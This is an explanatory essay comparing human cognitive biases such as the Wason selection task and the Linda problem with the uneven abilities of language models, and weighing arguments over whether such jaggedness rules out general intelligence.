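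Another limit on their list is working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Most adults can repeat back only about seven digits. This is one reason mental arithmetic is hard. To multiply 47 by 86, a person might work out that 47 × 80 is 3,760, remember that while working out that 47 × 6 is 282, and add the two to get 4,042. Each step is easy, but the intermediate results take up memory. With two four-digit numbers, most people lose track long before the end. Writing the steps down helps with memory but doesn't prevent mistakes, as Shanks's calculation of pi showed.

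### The Wason task and the Linda problem

People also make mistakes on problems small enough to fit in working memory. A cognitive bias is a systematic error in human judgement that appears under known conditions. In one of the most studied examples, the psychologist Peter Wason showed people four cards reading A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. He asked which cards they had to turn over to check the rule that any card with a vowel has an even number on its other side.

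- **A:** turn it over, because an odd number on the back would break the rule.
- **K:** leave it, because the rule doesn't mention consonants.
- **4:** leave it, because the rule allows either a vowel or a consonant on the back.
- **7:** turn it over, because a vowel on the back would break the rule.

Only five of the first 128 students Wason tested chose A and 7, according to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, while 46% chose A and 4, and 33% chose only A. *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* reports that typically around 10% of people have solved the abstract version in later studies. Very few people gave completely correct answers even after Wason warned them not to read the rule backwards, according to *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*.

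The task is much easier when the rule is social. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students in Florida to imagine checking whether people in a bar were obeying the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. The cards showed a beer, a Coke, and the ages 22 and 16. About three-quarters of the students correctly chose the beer and the 16-year-old. The logic is the same as before, with the beer replacing the A and the 16-year-old replacing the 7.

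The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby think people have a specialised ability to detect cheats, while others put more weight on familiarity with rules of this kind. In either case, people who reason correctly about drinkers often fail to apply the same logic to letters and numbers. This is a large exception to Mitchell's remark that one human skill can often predict similar skills.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky demonstrated another error, the conjunction fallacy, by describing an imaginary woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Respondents ranked how likely she was to be a bank teller, and how likely she was to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more likely than the first. Yet *Irrationality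 in humans and creativity in AI* reports that 85% of respondents ranked the second higher. When the researchers asked for ratings from 1 to 9 instead, 82% still made the error.

*The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* describes one explanation, which is that people take something like a weighted average of the two probabilities. If they think there is a 5% chance that Linda is a bank teller and a 90% chance that she is a feminist, a simple average gives a 47.5% chance that she is both, although the true figure can't be more than 5%.

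### Are these really errors of reasoning?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and others have argued that many such results reflect the questions as much as the people answering them. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* sets out a problem about breast cancer screening that Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage used. In percentages, 1% of the women screened have cancer, 80% of those with cancer test positive, and about 9.6% of those without it also test positive. The task is to find the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer.

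A problem about a cancer test can be stated in natural frequencies, which are counts of people, instead of probabilities. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, 950 also test positive. That makes 1,030 positive results, of which 80 are correct, so a woman who tests positive has about a 7.8% chance of having cancer. The information is the same in both versions, but significantly more people get the answer right with natural frequencies because they can see which numbers to divide.

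Gigerenzer also argues that biases often come from shortcuts that usually work. Judging what someone does by how well they fit a description is usually sensible, and only goes wrong when one option contains the other, as in the Linda problem. Some people may also take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, or "probable" to mean plausible. Their answers would then be reasonable for a slightly different question.

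This defence works better for some biases than others. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* reports that overconfidence shrinks when researchers use questions representative of those people normally face, but that the conjunction fallacy doesn't seem to shrink. The fallacy also appears in many populations and many kinds of task, so it is hard to blame on the wording of the Linda problem alone.

These errors are widespread, repeatable and well documented. A teacher who tries Wason's cards on a new class can expect most students to choose A, many to add the 4, and few to choose the 7. Psychologists also know some changes that help, such as using a familiar social rule, and some that don't, such as warning people not to read the rule backwards. These findings are useful even while psychologists disagree about what causes the errors, including those on the Linda problem. A hospital, for example,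 can print its screening results as counts out of 10,000 women before that debate is settled.

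## Does human unevenness answer the objection that language models are too uneven to be generally intelligent?

Critics often argue that a system can't be generally intelligent if it settles an open conjecture and then fails at something a child can do. The usual reply is the parity argument:

- Human abilities are uneven.
- Humans are generally intelligent.
- Therefore a system can be uneven and still be generally intelligent.

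The conclusion follows, but human unevenness only removes one reason for denying that a model is generally intelligent. It gives no reason to think that the model is. Similarly, penguins show that a bird needn't be able to fly, but not that every flightless animal is a bird. The argument also sets no limit on how uneven a generally intelligent system may be. Even people who consider language models generally intelligent don't say the same of a pocket calculator, which is excellent at arithmetic and useless at everything else.

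### Who makes the argument

In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, OpenAI co-founder Karpathy (2025) defends only the premise that human intelligence is uneven. He reproduces a drawing of human and artificial intelligence as two spiky shapes, and likes it for pointing out that human intelligence is "also jagged in its own different way". He attributes the difference to what each was optimized for. Evolution optimized human brains for the survival of a tribe in the jungle, while companies optimize models to imitate text, solve maths puzzles and win users' votes. He doesn't conclude that models are generally intelligent, and in the same post he wonders what it would look like to "crush all the benchmarks but still not get AGI".

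Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) go much further in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Nature commentary that argues current language models already have general intelligence. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, they think people confuse general intelligence with perfection, although no individual knows everything or can do every cognitive task. Apart from this parity argument, they cite fluent conversation, gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields as positive evidence, and note that we credit people with general intelligence on much less.

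They use parity to answer objections, such as the one about hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they reply that humans are prone to "false memories, cognitive biases and perceptual illusions" and often assert them confidently. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people study a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream". Later, many confidently remember seeing "sleep", which wasn't on the list. Some hallucinations look similar, because the model produces something false that fits the topic.

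The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare odd machine errors with optical illusions. Arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines can make the lines look unequal, and nobody treats this as evidence that people lack general intelligence, even though the mistake might seem silly to a creature that doesn't make it. They call AI "strange intelligence" because its pattern of abilities is unlike ours, and they call human intelligence "familiar". They think general intelligence is a matter of degree, and that no single scale can rank people and machines.

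### Are humans generally intelligent?

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, accept that human abilities are uneven but deny that humans are generally intelligent. People who call humans general may mean that an educated adult can do many kinds of things, or that a person can learn to specialise in anything. Goldfeder and colleagues think both claims are circular, because people who make them measure generality by the tasks humans are good at and then conclude that humans are general.

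When LeCun made this case in public, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", The Decoder reported. Universal intelligence is the ability to act intelligently in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis and Elon Musk make a weaker claim about humans. They argue that the brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, so it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind of intelligence, because their time, memory and attention are limited.

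Hassabis is right about how most people use the word, since "general" normally means wide-ranging, not unlimited. But the comparison with a Turing machine doesn't help him much. A home computer from the 1980s could also run any program if it had enough time and memory, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. People differ from such a computer because they learn many different things in a single lifetime, with limited time and memory.

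If LeCun's side is right, the parity argument fails because one of its premises is false. But the critics' objection fails too, because they can't fault a model for lacking a generality that nobody has. They would have to argue that models have a narrower range than people or learn new tasks more slowly. Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to measure how fast a system learns and how much it can learn. Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence, and set the opposite view aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse".

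Someone can also accept the whole parity argument and still think that models fall short. Hassabis calls human brains "extremely general", and Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that he considered current AI systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply to Chen and colleagues, rejects the comparison between people and models altogether. He argues that we can explain a language model's behaviour without appealing to intelligence, because its designers built it to predict the next piece of text, but that we have no such explanation for human behaviour. Grzankowski and colleagues had already questioned this kind of reasoning. To predict the word that follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a system has to do some logic, or something that serves the same purpose. Explaining its behaviour as prediction may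 therefore be compatible with explaining it as reasoning, just as we can explain a person's behaviour by their neurons and also by their reasons. Vannacci's test also seems impossible for any machine to pass, because it requires evidence that the known mechanism can't fully account for the system's behaviour, and a working machine's mechanism always does.

### One absurd mistake

The parity argument works best against the claim that a single absurd failure disproves general intelligence. Most university students fail Wason's four-card selection task, so by that standard they would not be generally intelligent either.

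Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss image classifiers, programs that label what is in a picture. Researchers can make a classifier badly mislabel an image by changing it so slightly that people see no difference. Critics took this as proof that the programs had never learned what the objects were. But in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see. A program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle is using a different method from ours, one with blind spots. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that enthusiasts likewise can't infer broad ability from one success, such as a high score on an IQ test.

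Some failures reveal little about reasoning. Models became notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues explain that a model receives the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than letter by letter. The mistake comes more from how the model receives the word than from an inability to count.

They also discuss an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says of the injured son, "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother died instead. People also give familiar answers to familiar-sounding questions without checking the details. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, although the Ark was Noah's.

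Coey (2026) points out in *On Jaggedness* that worst-case performance is the right measure when one mistake could do irreversible harm. However, it is a poor measure of overall ability, because if a very uneven system's worst performance ever matches a human's, its average will already be far above human level.

### An unfamiliar profile

Other critics object to the pattern as a whole, because a model's strengths and weaknesses are not distributed like a person's. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) sorts failures of everyday reasoning into those that resemble human biases and those that people typically avoid. False memories and the Moses question are good parallels for the biases, but not for the mistakes that people typically avoid. For those, a defender has to argue separately that general intelligence needn't be humanlike. Chen and colleagues do so by pointing out that humans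 can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can, and that nobody considers them less intelligent for it.

That argument is sound if general intelligence means reaching many goals in many environments, since the definition doesn't mention humans. It still leaves open whether models are more uneven than people. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure this. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation. The more these results differ from task to task, the more jagged the model. A model that is equally far above the human average on every task counts as perfectly smooth, and so does one that matches the average everywhere. Their worked example uses two of Google's models and two tests:

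| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maths contest (out of 15)** | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (+1.99) | 14.25 (+2.29) |
| **Visual puzzles** | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% (−1.02) | 75% (+0.47) |

The numbers in brackets are standard deviations above or below the human average. The gap between the two tests was 3.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.8 for Gemini 3 Pro. If people's scores on the two tests follow bell curves and correlate at 0.4, about one person in 165 would have a gap as wide as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and about one in ten would have a gap as wide as Gemini 3 Pro's. On this evidence, Gemini 3 Pro is unusually uneven by human standards but still within the human range.

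The evidence is thin, though. Morris and colleagues chose the two tests to illustrate the method, and the older model's results suited that purpose because they pointed in opposite directions. The calculation probably also understates the gap. The human maths average comes from people who are good at maths, so the models would look even stronger next to ordinary adults, and a score of 14.25 out of 15 leaves little room to show further strength.

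The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, uses the term "savant" AI for systems like these, which far exceed people at some tasks and fall well below them at others. She uses the idea to argue against the assumption that AI will rise from narrow ability to human level and then to superintelligence. Today's chatbots already surpass people in so many ways that their makers would have to make them worse at some things before they could pass for ordinary humans. If we wait for a machine that resembles us, we may not notice a more capable one.

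The savant comparison works for Schneider's purpose but is of little use to the parity argument. Savants prove that extreme unevenness occurs in humans, but the argument depends on examples that everyone accepts as generally intelligent, and a savant by definition has a cognitive or developmental disability. A critic could agree that a model is like Kim Peek and take this as support for the objection. The resemblance is also loose, because a savant typically has one or a few outstanding skills, while a language model is competent in many fields and sometimes makes bizarre mistakes in its best ones. An ordinary person who writes well but can't read a map is a safer example, though less striking.

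### Skills that don't transfer

A more serious objection is that models' successes are shallower than they look. Grzankowski and colleagues illustrate it with a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests but scores no better than chance on tests set by other teachers. The tutor would reasonably suspect that the student had cheated or memorised the answers. Pointing out that everyone has strengths and weaknesses would not answer that suspicion, because the poor results cast doubt on whether the student was ever good at arithmetic.

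Melanie Mitchell makes this case against language models in The Yale Review. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on a set of programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. Another neural network was highly accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones, but it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photo included a ruler, because doctors' photos of malignant lesions often did. Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, who argued in autumn 2025 that the problem has no easy fix: "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people."

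People also fail to transfer what they know, as when they spot the underage drinker but pick the wrong cards in the abstract version of Wason's selection task. So a failure to transfer doesn't prove that a skill is absent. But the parity argument can't show how well models transfer their skills, because it relies on facts about humans. The defenders have better evidence in the open mathematical conjectures that models settled in 2026, since the training data couldn't have contained the answers. This rules out simple memorisation in research mathematics, but it is little evidence of how well models transfer skills in law or medicine.

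Mitchell gives no figures for her claim that one skill predicts similar skills in humans but not in AI, but researchers could test it. They could give models pairs of problems that people consider similar and check whether solving one makes success on the other more likely. They would also have to give the same pairs to people, who may transfer their skills less reliably than she assumes. Comparing overall test scores across a large group of models would not be enough. Those scores would probably correlate, much as human scores do, because newer models tend to beat older ones on most tests at once, as Gemini 3 Pro beat its predecessor on both maths and visual puzzles. But this correlation would only show that some models are better than others overall.

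### Errors that nobody expects

Even if a model's skills are real, users may not be able to tell when it will fail. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, argue that jaggedness is a problem because of the type of failures as well as their number. They asked three leading models of late 2025 to build a web page for practising chess positions in which one move gives checkmate. The models wrote competent code for a board with draggable pieces, but most often filled it with invalid positions. In one, it was White's turn to move although Black was in check. A novice programmer might have struggled with the draggable pieces, but would have checked that the puzzles worked. When the researchers gave Claude Code repeated feedback, it kept using the same failing approach, although it had loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions. Newer models may well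 manage this task, as Mineault and colleagues expected.

Mineault and colleagues think models lack abilities that leave few traces in text, such as monitoring one's own work, and they look for evidence in METR's data on long tasks. If every step of a task were equally likely to go wrong, someone who completed 90-minute tasks half the time would complete a 16-hour task less than once in a thousand attempts. The people in METR's data completed about 20% of 16-hour tasks. The curve that Mineault and colleagues fit to models since GPT-4 implies about 3% for a model that also completes 90-minute tasks half the time. They suggest that people do better because they notice their mistakes and recover from them. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if some people knew how to do the long tasks and others didn't, because the experts would keep the success rate up even if nobody recovered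 from mistakes.

Pointing out that humans are uneven too doesn't answer this objection, because well-known human errors, such as those on Wason's card task, are fairly predictable. People also have some idea of their own limits. A commenter on Daily Nous says that a philosophy professor could tell you roughly where their answers might be weak, whereas a language model's errors are "completely unpredictable".

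That last claim is too strong. Mineault and colleagues cite research by Keyon Vafa and others as evidence that people can find it hard to predict where a model's abilities end. But they also report notable progress in building programs that predict when AI systems will succeed, including work by Lexin Zhou and colleagues that appeared in Nature in 2026. If a program can predict a model's errors, the errors have a pattern, even if users haven't learned it. Predictability also depends on the kind of error. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate a model's systematic errors from its random ones. People can learn to expect a mistake that a model makes every time, but they can learn only how often random mistakes happen.

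Being hard to predict doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, since predictability depends partly on what the observer knows, but it does make the system harder to use. Gans (2026) explains why in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, using an imaginary bridge whose supports are alternately 2 and 8 metres apart. The supports stand for things the model knows, and the long gaps are where it is unreliable. The average gap is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance over the long gaps, so the average gap they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A person who considers gaps of up to 6 metres safe would be right to stay off, even though the simple average is within that limit.

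Doubling the number of supports cuts the gaps to 1 and 4 metres and the average gap a person experiences to 3.4 metres. The bridge is then safe enough for this person, although it is as uneven as before in relative terms. Gans's model is theoretical and assumes that people's tasks are spread evenly along the bridge. Real users can avoid work that has gone badly before, but they learn slowly when there are many kinds of task and reliability varies sharply between them. Someone who could see the supports could use the short spans and find another way around the long ones, without waiting for a better bridge.
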